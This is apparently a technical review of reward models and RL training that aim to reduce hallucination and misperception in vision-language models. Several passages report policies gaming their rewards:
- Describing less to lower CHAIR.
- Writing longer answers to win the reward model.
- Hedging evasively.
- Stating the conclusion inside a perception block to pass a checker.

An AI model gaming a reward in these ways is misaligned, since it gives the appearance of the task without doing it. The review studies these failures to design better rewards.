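An even simpler method, picking the answer to which the untrained 2-billion-parameter model assigns the highest probability, did about as well, reaching 76.0%. The same method scores only 56.9% as a judge on VL-RewardBench, not far above guessing. On MathVista and MMMU, where the most common answer was more reliable, majority voting beat the trained head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

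### Learning from the policy's own errors

The policies' own mistakes may be a better comparison for this job than edited captions. The researchers used answer keys and CHAIR to sort the policies' answers into correct and incorrect, then paired one of each for the same prompt. Selecting captions with a head trained on 3,462 such pairs cut the share with a hallucinated object by 5.1 percentage points compared with no selection (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When they left the second set of caption prompts out of training, the cut on that set was still 4.1 points.

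The same head scored lower on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5% compared with 67.9% for the head trained on edited captions, and its accuracy on hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. This may be partly because 70% of the new pairs were mathematics and knowledge questions. The loss doesn't seem inevitable, because with a 4-billion-parameter base model, continuing from the edited-caption head instead of starting afresh gave 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% before the extra training. The caption results are for heads on the 2-billion-parameter model, so they don't establish whether this 4-billion-parameter version would also choose better captions.

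The main limit on this result is that CHAIR was used both to label the caption pairs and to measure the outcome. Captions that mention little score better on CHAIR, so a head could lower the rate just by preferring captions that name fewer objects, whether or not those objects are in the picture. Holding out one set of prompts tests whether the head works on new prompts, but not whether the captions are more accurate by any other standard. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects.

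The result was similar for generated images, with an object detector as the verifier. A text-to-image model drew twelve pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a randomly chosen picture passed the detector's checks 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on pictures that had passed or failed those checks raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, while choosing with one trained on edited captions lowered it by 6.5. Here too, the same detector provided both the labels and the test.

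Training the policy on the selected answers gave much weaker evidence for the method. One round of DPO on pairs from the verifiers lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 44.6% to 41.4%, but DPO on randomly ordered pairs lowered it to 41.2%. DPO on pairs labelled by the edited-caption head lowered it further, to 39.0%, partly by making captions 7% shorter. So a reward that helps choose among finished captions may add little when the policy trains on those choices, at least after one small update.

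### How both findings can hold

A correlation above 0.9 across six judges doesn't imply that the score can rank reward models that are close together. The judges that Li, Wei and colleagues tested on VL-RewardBench ranged from 33.9% to 62.5%, so the six in the best-of-N experiment probably differed widely in general ability. The heads that Li, Fan and colleagues compared were often within a point or two of each other, and the score may be too imprecise to rank models that close.

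The tasks also differ. Each MMMU-Pro question has one correct option, so a judge that can solve the question will find the correct answer among eight. Sixteen captions of the same photograph may all be mostly right, and the one with the fewest errors can be hard to identify even for a judge that can recognize typical errors.

Pairwise accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether or not it changes which output is selected. Suppose five captions run from A, the best, to E, the worst, which makes ten pairs. One reward model orders them A, B, D, E, C and another orders them B, C, A, D, E. Each gets two pairs wrong and scores 80%, but only the first model picks the best caption.

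Li, Fan and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on how well it picks the best sample from one's own policy. This is easy for mathematics, where an answer key identifies the correct samples, but for open-ended descriptions someone has to compare the captions with the photograph. The test then requires the same human work that the reward model was meant to save.

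## Optimisation experiments: hallucination as the target

Training a vision-language model to hallucinate less usually lowers the measured rate of hallucination. In many experiments the model also says less about the image, so the rate means little without a measure of how much its answers still describe.

### Why captioners guess

The captioning models that Rohrbach and colleagues studied often hallucinated more after being trained to optimise CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) reports the same pattern in later models.

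Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise absent objects enough. It is based on the cosine similarity between the words of a caption and those of the human captions, so a caption with enough correct words can still score well. In a simplified version that gives every content word the same weight, the similarity is

matching words ÷ √(words in the caption × words in the human caption)

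Suppose the human caption has six content words and the model's has four, three of which match. The similarity is 3/√24, or 0.61. Adding an object to the model's caption raises the similarity to 0.73 if the human caption also mentions it and lowers it to 0.55 if not. The gain from a correct guess is nearly twice the loss from a wrong one, so adding the object raises the expected similarity whenever the chance of a match is above about 35%. Real CIDEr also compares phrases and gives rare words more weight, but the incentive to guess is similar.

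To see how the metrics treat a corrected caption, the researchers blocked a captioner from naming absent objects. For one photograph with no cat in it, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" became "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it," but the CIDEr score fell from 69.7 to 52.5. Across three captioners, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of hallucinated objects was only 0.19 to 0.26.

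Training a captioner to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones had the opposite effect. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.7% to 8.2%, even though CIDEr dropped from 100.4 to 79.3.

### LLaVA-RLHF: giving the reward model the facts

Sun and colleagues trained on human judgements instead of a similarity score. For about $3,000, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers from the team's own fine-tuned LLaVA model, putting accuracy before helpfulness. The team trained a single reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the policy on about 72,000 prompts.

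The plain reward model missed some hallucinations, and the policy learned to earn more reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The remedy, which the paper calls factually augmented RLHF, has three parts:

- The reward model receives text about the image as well as the image itself. For photographs from COCO, this is five captions written by people. For questions from the multiple-choice dataset A-OKVQA, it is three written explanations of the answer.
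- Where a question has an answer key, the policy loses reward for choosing the wrong option.
- The policy also loses reward for length, measured in tokens.

If the reward model can't tell from the pixels that a clock is digital, it may be able to read this in a caption.

The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 graded both tests. LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness, while MMHal-Bench gives higher scores for less hallucination.

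| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model made the policy score much better on helpfulness but no better on hallucination. Only the augmented version improved both. The table doesn't show which part of the remedy helped, because the augmented run added all three parts together. The length penalty alone might explain some of the gain. MMHal-Bench has just 96 questions, so a rise of 0.3 is weak evidence. Better fine-tuning data had already raised the score from 1.3 to 1.8 before any reinforcement learning.

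The remedy needs captions, explanations or answer keys for the training images, both to train the reward model and to train the policy against it, though the finished policy needs only the image. COCO already has captions, but a developer who wanted to train on users' photographs would have to pay people to write them or rely on a model that might misread the images. Captions are also incomplete in the same way as reference answers, because people often leave objects out, as Rohrbach and colleagues note.

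### M-HalDetect: labels on passages

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) collected labels for individual passages instead of choices between whole answers. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions that the vision-language model InstructBLIP generated for 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators marked passages as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" (subjective remarks, such as a comment on the vibrancy of city life) or unsure.

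The reward model classifies each sentence. Its score for a whole description, where lower is better, is

average over sentences of −log(probability that the sentence contains no hallucination)

If the reward model assigns three sentences probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.45. Deleting the third sentence improves the score to 0.08, even if that sentence is true.

A version with only two classes, accurate and inaccurate, classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. But it counted analysis as accurate and gave it very high scores, probably because recognising a vague remark as harmless is easier than checking a factual claim. Selecting answers with this version would have favoured descriptions full of such remarks, so Gunjal and colleagues used a version that treated analysis as a separate class.

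Annotators then checked descriptions of 50 new photographs and measured the share of words in accurate passages, excluding passages of analysis. InstructBLIP's ordinary descriptions were 71% accurate. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 descriptions raised this to 82%, and the best of 64 to 87%. The inaccurate share fell from 29% to 13%, which is the paper's headline 55% reduction. The 64 descriptions varied widely, and the one the reward model ranked worst averaged only 53% accuracy.

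Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 responses also lowered the inaccurate share for other models, from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA and from 52.4% to 29.3% for mPLUG-Owl. The mPLUG-Owl result is a 44% reduction, although the paper's abstract gives 57%.

Best-of-64 is too slow for everyday use, so the team also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labelled passages. A variant of DPO raised the probability of accurate passages and lowered that of inaccurate ones. This brought accuracy to 83%, a 41% cut in hallucination, without adding computation when the model is in use.

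Training against analysis as well gave 70%, slightly worse than no training. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis. If training makes that sentence less likely, the description can continue past the details the model can give accurately. They also noticed that descriptions were slightly more generic after optimisation, which their accuracy measure wouldn't detect.

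### Severity weights and credit for single words

The severity weights that Xiao and colleagues use come from their detector, which rates each hallucinated sentence from 1, for a minor detail, to 3, for an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene. A program adds up these ratings and divides by the number of sentences to get a severity S, which goes into the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio of the chosen answer − S × log-ratio of the rejected answer ] )

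The log-ratios are the same as in ordinary DPO. If one of five sentences is wrong, S is 0.2 for a minor error and 0.6 for a major one. At the start of training, the major error therefore makes the push against the rejected answer three times as strong as the minor one does.

The severity weights added little to the benefit of finding errors sentence by sentence. The table shows the share of detailed descriptions with a hallucinated object and, on a separate benchmark, AMBER, the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned.

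| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 53.6% |
| Sentence-level feedback, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Sentence-level feedback, severity-weighted DPO | 5.3% | 47.3% |

Sentence-level feedback reduced hallucination the most but also lowered coverage, while coarser feedback raised coverage slightly.

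A reward can also apply to units smaller than a sentence. RLHF-V gave corrected words extra weight, and *CHiP* (2025) combined preference training on whole answers, segments and tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) uses a small reward model to detect hallucinations so that the system can intervene while the vision-language model is still writing its answer.

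Reinforcement learning with standard GRPO handles long descriptions poorly because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. If a description correctly mentions a fence but invents a bench and scores below the group's average, training makes both words less likely. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by weighting tokens individually. The policy calculates the probability of each token in its answer twice, once from the image alone and once with object labels and human captions added. The ratio of the two shows whether the extra facts support the token.

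Suppose the facts raise the probability of "fence" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lower that of "bench" from 0.3 to 0.1. The ratios are 2 and 1/3. If these were the only tokens, dividing each ratio by their geometric mean would give weights of 2.45 and 0.41. If the answer scored above average, training strengthens "fence" more than "bench". If it scored below average, the method inverts the weights, so most of the penalty falls on "bench". The method applies the weights only when a separate hallucination score puts the answer on the same side of the average.

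Qwen3-VL-4B trained with ordinary GRPO hallucinated 7.2% of the objects it mentioned on AMBER and covered 71.5% of the annotated objects. Adding token weights while keeping the same overall reward lowered hallucination to 3.9% and raised coverage to 76.2%. Like LLaVA-RLHF, this method needs annotated images during training.

### Fewer errors by saying less

The main objection to these results is that a model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less, hedging or keeping to safe subjects. CHAIR's bias towards short answers, also noted in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), can be very large. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without further training, 60.9% of InstructBLIP's captions contained a hallucinated object when the prompt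 asked for a detailed description, but only 3.1% did when it asked for a short caption.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP with PPO on a reward that counted only hallucinated objects:

reward = 1 − CHAIR per object

Caption precision, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, rose from 72.9% to 93.7%. Recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions, fell from 71.3% to 20.6% because the policy avoided errors by naming very few objects.

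Most methods have a milder version of this problem. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) compares mitigation methods on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, including some that only change how the model chooses its next word. Methods that hallucinated less generally also had lower recall. The correlation between hallucination and recall was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. On CHAIR, only two methods reduced hallucination while preserving recall.

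Preference training produces the same trade-off in newer models. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with mDPO and two other DPO variants. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 8.0% to between 5.9% and 6.4%, while coverage fell from 74.2% to between 66.6% and 68.8%. On Gemma3-4B, two of the three methods kept coverage steady but barely reduced hallucination. The third reduced hallucination more but lost three points of coverage.

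Hedging is harder to measure. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question asks about the gender of a person riding a motorcycle, although nobody is riding it. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the motorcycle was parked and the image didn't give enough information, then added that the rider could be a man or a woman. The answer avoids guessing a gender but doesn't clearly correct the false assumption that there is a rider. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend pairing it with a test of helpfulness.

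A shorter answer can be just as informative, so length alone can't settle the objection. *Less is More* (2024) tests a method that makes models end their answers sooner, using truncation and a length penalty as controls, and measures object recall as well as hallucination. If truncation gives the same levels of hallucination and recall, the training has only made answers shorter.

### Rewards that count omissions

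The simplest reply is to reward recall as well as precision. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their first reward with the F1 score:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The untrained model has an F1 of 0.72, while the policy that names very little has only 0.34. Training on F1 gave 93.2% precision and 70.2% recall, so nearly all the reduction in hallucination remained and the model still covered almost as many objects as before. Captions shortened from 110 tokens to 81, mostly without losing labelled objects. These figures come from one training run, and the reward used the same kind of object labels as the test.

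An object detector can supply the labels instead of people. With detector labels, 22.3% of captions contained a hallucinated object after training, compared with 17.8% with human labels and 59.1% before training. But when the detector misses an object, the policy loses reward for correctly mentioning it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compare each answer's coverage with that of the original model's description of the same image. Losing coverage reduces the credit for avoiding hallucinations, and finding additional objects earns more reward. A separate term penalises very short or repetitive answers. Removing parts of this reward shows what each one prevents:

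| Reward for Qwen3-VL-4B | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the penalty for short or repetitive answers | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| Without the coverage term | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| Without the hallucination term | 5.6% | 77.2% |

By hallucination rate alone, the second row is the best. It comes from a policy that gives extremely short answers with little useful content.

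Object labels can't reward a correct colour or a useful detail about the background. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) therefore uses a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the policy's caption with a reference caption. The judge lists their differences, checks each against the image and rates the severity of any error or omission on either side. The reference doesn't count as the truth, so the policy can earn reward for a correct detail that it lacks. One version of the reward is

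½ − ½ × (policy's weighted errors − reference's weighted errors) ÷ (largest weight × number of differences)

Suppose the judge finds five differences, the largest weight is 1.6, and the weighted errors are 2.6 for the policy and 1.0 for the reference. The reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/8 = 0.4. A caption as good as the reference gets 0.5.

For comparison, the same judge gave each caption a single overall score. Policies trained on that score hallucinated less but omitted more facts, and their captions became much shorter. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption. Before training, the average score on Capability, a captioning benchmark that measures both correctness and thoroughness, was 69.5. It fell to 65.8 after training on the overall score without a reference, but rose to 71.5 with the claim-by-claim reward.

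Changing the severity weights moves the policy along the trade-off:

| Weights for minor, moderate and severe errors | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier weights probably make the policy more cautious because the judge tends to rate invented facts as more severe than missing ones. Someone still has to choose the weights, and no setting will suit every user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted captions to be more correct or more complete.

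*ClaimDiff-RL* also penalises hedging. The judge counts vague wording as an error when the image is clear, and there is a further penalty for using phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" too often. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so an empty or non-committal caption can't get the full reward. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly combines precision with recall and gives an empty caption no credit for precision. *VCap* (2026) uses a reward model to check for both omitted and contradicted facts.

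### What object labels miss

Like CHAIR, the F1 reward checks only whether objects are present, so it misses other kinds of error. More than half of the errors that people corrected for RLHF-V would have had no effect on either measure.

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, InstructBLIP described "a pair of zebras" fighting before training. After training, it described several zebras, some "standing on top of each other" and others running around. Nguyen and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the two captions disagree about how many zebras there are and what they are doing. CHAIR does not detect this disagreement because it registers only that both captions mention a zebra.

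COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, and this limit also matters more in training. If a policy is rewarded for finding those objects, mentioning an awning or a chimney doesn't change its reward, whether or not one is in the image. The policy can improve its score by naming common labelled objects and leaving out everything else, and recall over the same 80 kinds won't measure what was left out.

Training on objects may still reduce other errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked whole sentences with help from GPT-4 and found that the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's sentences containing a hallucination fell from 34.5% to 13.7%. But Xiao and colleagues found much smaller gains on relations and actions than on the presence and number of objects. They attribute this partly to having too few relationship errors in their training pairs.

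A judge that checks individual claims can cover all these types if it reads the image correctly. Three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini 3 Pro's labels for *ClaimDiff-RL* and accepted 87%. Omissions seem harder to judge than false claims. Gemini's and GPT-5.2's error counts per caption correlated at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. Gemini also found fewer hallucinations when it had no human caption to compare against, with 0.97 per caption instead of 1.52 for the same policy.

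## Optimisation experiments: misreading the image inside a chain of reasoning

A model can get a geometry problem wrong because it misread the diagram or because it made a mathematical error. A reward that checks only the final answer gives both errors the same score, so it does little to teach the policy to read diagrams correctly.

A model is shown a right triangle with short sides labelled 5 and 12 and asked for the length of the third side. One solution misreads the 5 as a 9, applies Pythagoras's theorem correctly and gets √(81 + 144) = 15. The right answer is 13, so the solution gets a reward of 0. If two of four sampled solutions are right, GRPO gives every token in the two wrong solutions an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes the model less likely to misread the 5, but also less likely to read the 12 correctly or to use the theorem.

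If the question is multiple choice, another solution might misread the 5 as a 6, get √180, or about 13.4, and still earn the full reward by picking the nearest option, 13. Training then reinforces the misreading. Over many problems, misreadings should still earn less reward on average than correct readings, but learning this way is slow and noisy.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on final answers and then sorted 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them the model had misread the image, for example by attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. The others were faulty reasoning, arithmetic slips and final answers that didn't match the working. This is one small model on four benchmarks, so the share could be quite different with other models or benchmarks. But Zhang, Qiu and colleagues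 (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, also compared a model's errors on the benchmark WeMath before and after GRPO, and found that reasoning errors fell substantially while perception errors hardly changed.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

PAPO, the method that Wang, Guo and colleagues propose, adds a bonus to GRPO for answers that become less probable when most of the image is hidden. A program blacks out a random 60% or so of the image patches, and the policy computes the probability of its own answer again:

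ratio = probability with the full image ÷ probability with the masked image

bonus = ratio − log(ratio) − 1

If a token's probability is 0.8 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one, the ratio is 4 and the bonus is 1.61. If masking makes no difference, the bonus is 0. The bonus then gets a small weight, 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The formula does not take into account whether the answer is right. A policy that misreads a blurry 5 as a 9 may rely on the pixels as much as one that reads it correctly, and in that case it would earn the same bonus. Only the ordinary reward for the final answer favours the correct reading.

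PAPO raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 58.8% with GRPO to 61.7%. About 60% of that gain came from a single benchmark on counting objects in synthetic scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The largest improvement in the abstract, 17.5% in relative terms, is over a run with DAPO (a variant of GRPO without the drift penalty) that collapsed during training. With an extra term to stabilise it, DAPO scored 62.3%, against 63.2% for PAPO. PAPO can also collapse if the bonus has too much weight.

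Zhang, Qiu and colleagues included PAPO in their own comparison on six benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, PAPO beat GRPO by 1.6 points, but the version built on DAPO scored 0.7 points lower than plain DAPO. At 3 billion parameters, both versions improved on their baselines, by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

### Asking about the image separately

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' method, PEARL, tests the policy's perception directly. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the facts a problem depends on, with short answers that a program can check. For the triangle, one question might be what length is marked on the shortest side. The policy answers the whole checklist five times without reasoning first.

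If every answer is wrong, training skips the reasoning problem. Otherwise, it multiplies each solution's advantage by the average share of correct checklist answers, capped at 0.5. If a policy gets 35% of the checklist right, an advantage of +1 becomes +0.35. The checklist answers also receive their own reward, with a weight of 0.1 in training.

PEARL applies the same multiplier to every solution to a problem. It checks whether the policy can read the image, but not whether the policy read it correctly in a particular solution. If the policy usually reads the triangle correctly on the checklist, the solution where it misread the 5 as a 6 and guessed 13 gets as much credit as one where it read both sides correctly.

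On the six benchmarks, PEARL averaged 47.9% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 45.1% for DAPO. Most of this improvement seems to come from practice at reading images. Setting the weight of the checklist reward to zero lowered the average to 44.8%, close to ordinary GRPO. In another experiment, training only on checklists made from a set of geometry problems raised the average from 40.1% to 42.4%, nearly as much as training on the problems themselves (43.0%). Training on both raised it to 45.4%.

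A longer checklist, based on a detailed description of each image, scored 45.5%, lower than the short one. The extra questions covered more of the image but were less relevant to the problem. PEARL also raised the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 62.0% to 63.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 61.1%. Both runs limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that tends to reason at length.

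### Splitting the blame within a solution

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, check the perception in each solution. They prompt the policy to write what it sees and what it infers in separate, alternating blocks. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, then gets the question and the perception blocks but not the image. If it reaches the right answer, the solution passes the perception check.

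A right final answer earns 1 and a passed perception check earns 0.3. The advantage is the total minus the group's average. When the final answer is wrong, the method, called MoCA, also changes the advantage of the perception tokens by 20% of its size, upwards if the check passed and downwards if it failed. For a group with one solution of each kind, the average reward is 0.65 and the advantages are:

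| Final answer | Perception check | Reward | Reasoning tokens | Perception tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passed | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Right | Failed | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | Passed | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Wrong | Failed | 0 | −0.65 | −0.78 |

The paper calls a wrong answer "bad thinking" when the response passes the check and "bad seeing" when it fails. The correction is in the right direction in both cases, but partial. A correct reading in a wrong solution still loses probability, though a fifth less than before. If the policy misreads the 5 as a 9, its sound algebra takes the full penalty of −0.65. Training also still reinforces a misreading that happens to lead to the right answer.

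The method clearly helped on tasks that depend on fine detail. On V*, a test of finding small things in large photographs, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6%. It scored 79.7% without the perception reward and 83.1% with the reward but without the 20% adjustment, so each part contributed about half of the gain. On MathVista and MMMU, the version without the perception reward did slightly better than the full method.

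To test the perception check, Wang, Xu and colleagues had three people judge 979 sets of perception blocks. The text-only model agreed with the majority in 86.3% of cases, and most of its errors were rejections of descriptions that people found sufficient. The people didn't see the images either. They judged whether the description was enough to deduce the known answer, not whether it was true.

A policy can also pass the check by putting its conclusion in a perception block. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The last perception block includes the conclusion that AWS is the correct answer, so the text-only model only has to copy it.

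### Labelling each step from its continuations

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which should make it easier to find the point where things went wrong. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, estimated the step labels for training automatically:

1. InternVL2.5 models write four solutions to each question, and a program divides each solution into at most twelve steps.
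2. For each step, a model continues the solution from that point 16 times.
3. The step counts as correct if at least one of the 16 continuations reaches the known answer.

This produced labels for about 2 million steps in 400,000 solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict the labels from the image, the question and the steps so far, and each solution's score was the average of its step scores. Using this model to pick the best of eight solutions raised InternVL2.5-8B's average over seven reasoning benchmarks by 8.4 points and the 78-billion-parameter version's by 5.9.

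The labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, which depends on both perception and logic. Suppose a step misreads the short side of the triangle as 9, and each continuation has a 10% chance of correcting this or guessing the answer anyway. The chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, so the false step would usually get a "correct" label. If the continuations guessed randomly among four answer options, the chance would be 99%. Conversely, if a step reads the diagram correctly but the model can't do the mathematics that follows, all 16 continuations fail and the step gets an "incorrect" label.

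Requiring more than one successful continuation in 16 would reduce the false "correct" labels, but Wang, Gao and colleagues found that it made the reward model worse. *GM-PRM* (2025) describes a later approach that keeps only the labels on which continuations from a strong model and a weak model agree. This should remove labels that depend on one model's ability, though both models may misread the same diagram.

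About 10% of the steps in the training data are labelled "incorrect", compared with 29% in VisualProcessBench, a test set from the same project in which people labelled 26,950 steps. Lenient labelling may not explain the whole gap, because the test set's solutions came from different models and its questions may be harder. The human labels may also contain errors, since thirteen people finished them in three days, or about 40 seconds per step if they worked eight hours a day. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) still uses both datasets in its experiments.

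### Checking the facts that a step relies on

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows VisualPRM rewarding a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that isn't in the figure. Their remedy, explicit visual premise verification, checks claims about the image separately from the logic. For each step, the policy has to state which visible fact the step relies on, if any. A separate model reads the image once and lists the facts it finds, such as lengths, right angles and how the parts of a figure fit together. A program compares the policy's claims with this list and gives each claim a support score between 0 and 1.

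The geometric mean of these scores, r, determines how much the visual steps count:

gate = σ(10 × (r − 0.5))

step reward = gate × the step verifier's score, which runs from −1 to 1

Suppose the solution to the triangle problem gives sides of 9 and 12 and a right angle, but the extracted list has 5, 12 and a right angle. The claim about the 9 gets a score of nearly 0. Even if the other claims get 0.95, r is about 0.01 and the gate is about 0.007, so every visual step gets a reward close to zero, including the correct ones. Steps without a visual claim keep their full scores. Penalising only the false claim would be more precise. The program also accepts numbers within 15% of each other, so a small misreading, such as 13 for 12, would pass.

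On VisualProcessBench, the team's verifier achieved a macro-F1 of 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM and 67.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro-F1 averages how well a model identifies correct steps and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The improvement probably comes from the list of extracted facts that the verifier also receives. Its macro-F1 was 62.1 without the list and 59.8 with the facts scrambled. The gate can't be responsible, because a step counts as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

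The gate can matter when the scores rank whole solutions. Using the gated scores to choose the best of eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B gave an average of 46.4% over the paper's six benchmarks, compared with 45.1% using VisualPRM. The gated scores led by 1.0 point for the 26-billion-parameter policy and by 4.2 points for the 38-billion one. Oddly, VisualPRM led by more than six points for both of the smaller policies on the version of MathVerse where the model has to read everything from the image.

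### Lowering the credit of false claims

Perceval, from Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, works on the words themselves. It compares a response with the image claim by claim and returns the exact passages it finds false. During GRPO training, only the tokens in those passages get a different advantage:

new advantage = advantage − 0.1 × |advantage|

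If the solution that misread the 5 as a 9 has an advantage of −1, the misreading gets −1.1 and everything else, including the algebra, stays at −1. If the lucky solution has an advantage of +1, the misread 6 still gets +0.9. Explicit premise verification would remove nearly all the credit for the lucky solution's visual steps, though the paper uses it to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy.

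Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on V* from 83.3% to 78.5%, below the 80.1% of plain GRPO. Min, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty also falls on harmless words within the flagged passages.

V* has only 191 questions, so the gain over GRPO amounts to just six more correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter model and four for the 7-billion-parameter one. Both models also gained about three points on MathVision, even though Perceval checked only perception tasks during training. The larger model lost 0.7 points on ChartQA.

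Perceval can also correct a response after training. The system cuts the response off just before the first false claim and lets the policy continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of correction, the smaller model reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses.

### Does the verifier see better than the policy?

| Method | What checks the reading of the image | What the check has to go on |
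|---|---|---|
| PAPO | The policy's own probabilities | The full image and a masked copy |
| PEARL | An answer key written by GPT-4.1 | The image, question and known answer |
| MoCA | A text-only model | The policy's description, without the image |
| VisualPRM's labels | Sampled continuations | The image and the known answer |
| Explicit premise verification | A 7-billion-parameter fact extractor | The image and question |
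| Perceval | A 3- or 7-billion-parameter checker | The image, question and response |

Perceval has the same base model and size as the policy it trains. It learned from annotations by stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may have become better at detecting false claims. But those annotations can't restore a detail the image encoder loses. Even so, checking one claim is easier than solving the whole problem, as with the self-checks in RLAIF-V.

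PEARL's answer key comes from a larger model, GPT-4.1, which is given the original answer as a guide. For example, if the model knows that a right triangle has a hypotenuse of 13 and another side of 12, it can work out that the remaining side is 5 without reading it from the image. But where GPT-4.1 misreads a detail, the policy loses reward for reading it correctly.

Only the fact extractor has been measured directly. Wang, Guan and colleagues had people check its output for 534 problems. The image supported 82% of the facts the extractor listed, and the extractor found 92% of the facts that the solutions needed. That is good for a small model, but it is a problem for the gate, which nearly closes if a single claim has no support. If missed facts are independent, a correct solution with three visual claims would have at least one unsupported claim about 23% of the time. The gate also does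 not check steps that the policy fails to declare as relying on the image, which were 5.9% of such steps overall and 10.6% for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

### Failures to combine seeing and reasoning

A policy can read the image correctly, know the mathematics and still get the problem wrong. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathLens, a benchmark that separates this failure from misreading the image or not knowing the mathematics. Each of its 926 geometry problems comes from a formal list of facts, such as "angle DFB is 65°". A program turns the list into a diagram, a complete text description and roughly seven simple questions about what the diagram shows. If a model answers all the simple questions correctly and solves the problem from the text but not from the diagram, the failure counts as an integration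 error.

As models got better at perception and reasoning, integration errors made up a growing share of the remaining errors, and reinforcement learning did little to reduce them. Their share could have grown without their number increasing. If a model makes 60 perception errors, 30 reasoning errors and 10 integration errors, halving the first two kinds raises the share of integration errors from 10% to 18%. Some integration errors may also be perception errors, since the simple questions don't test whether a model can find the relevant lines in the diagram while solving the problem.

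Wang, Guo and colleagues found a related shift when they followed up 60 problems on which the GRPO model had misread the image. After PAPO training, 41% of the answers were right, 24% still had a perception error and 25% failed for another reason.

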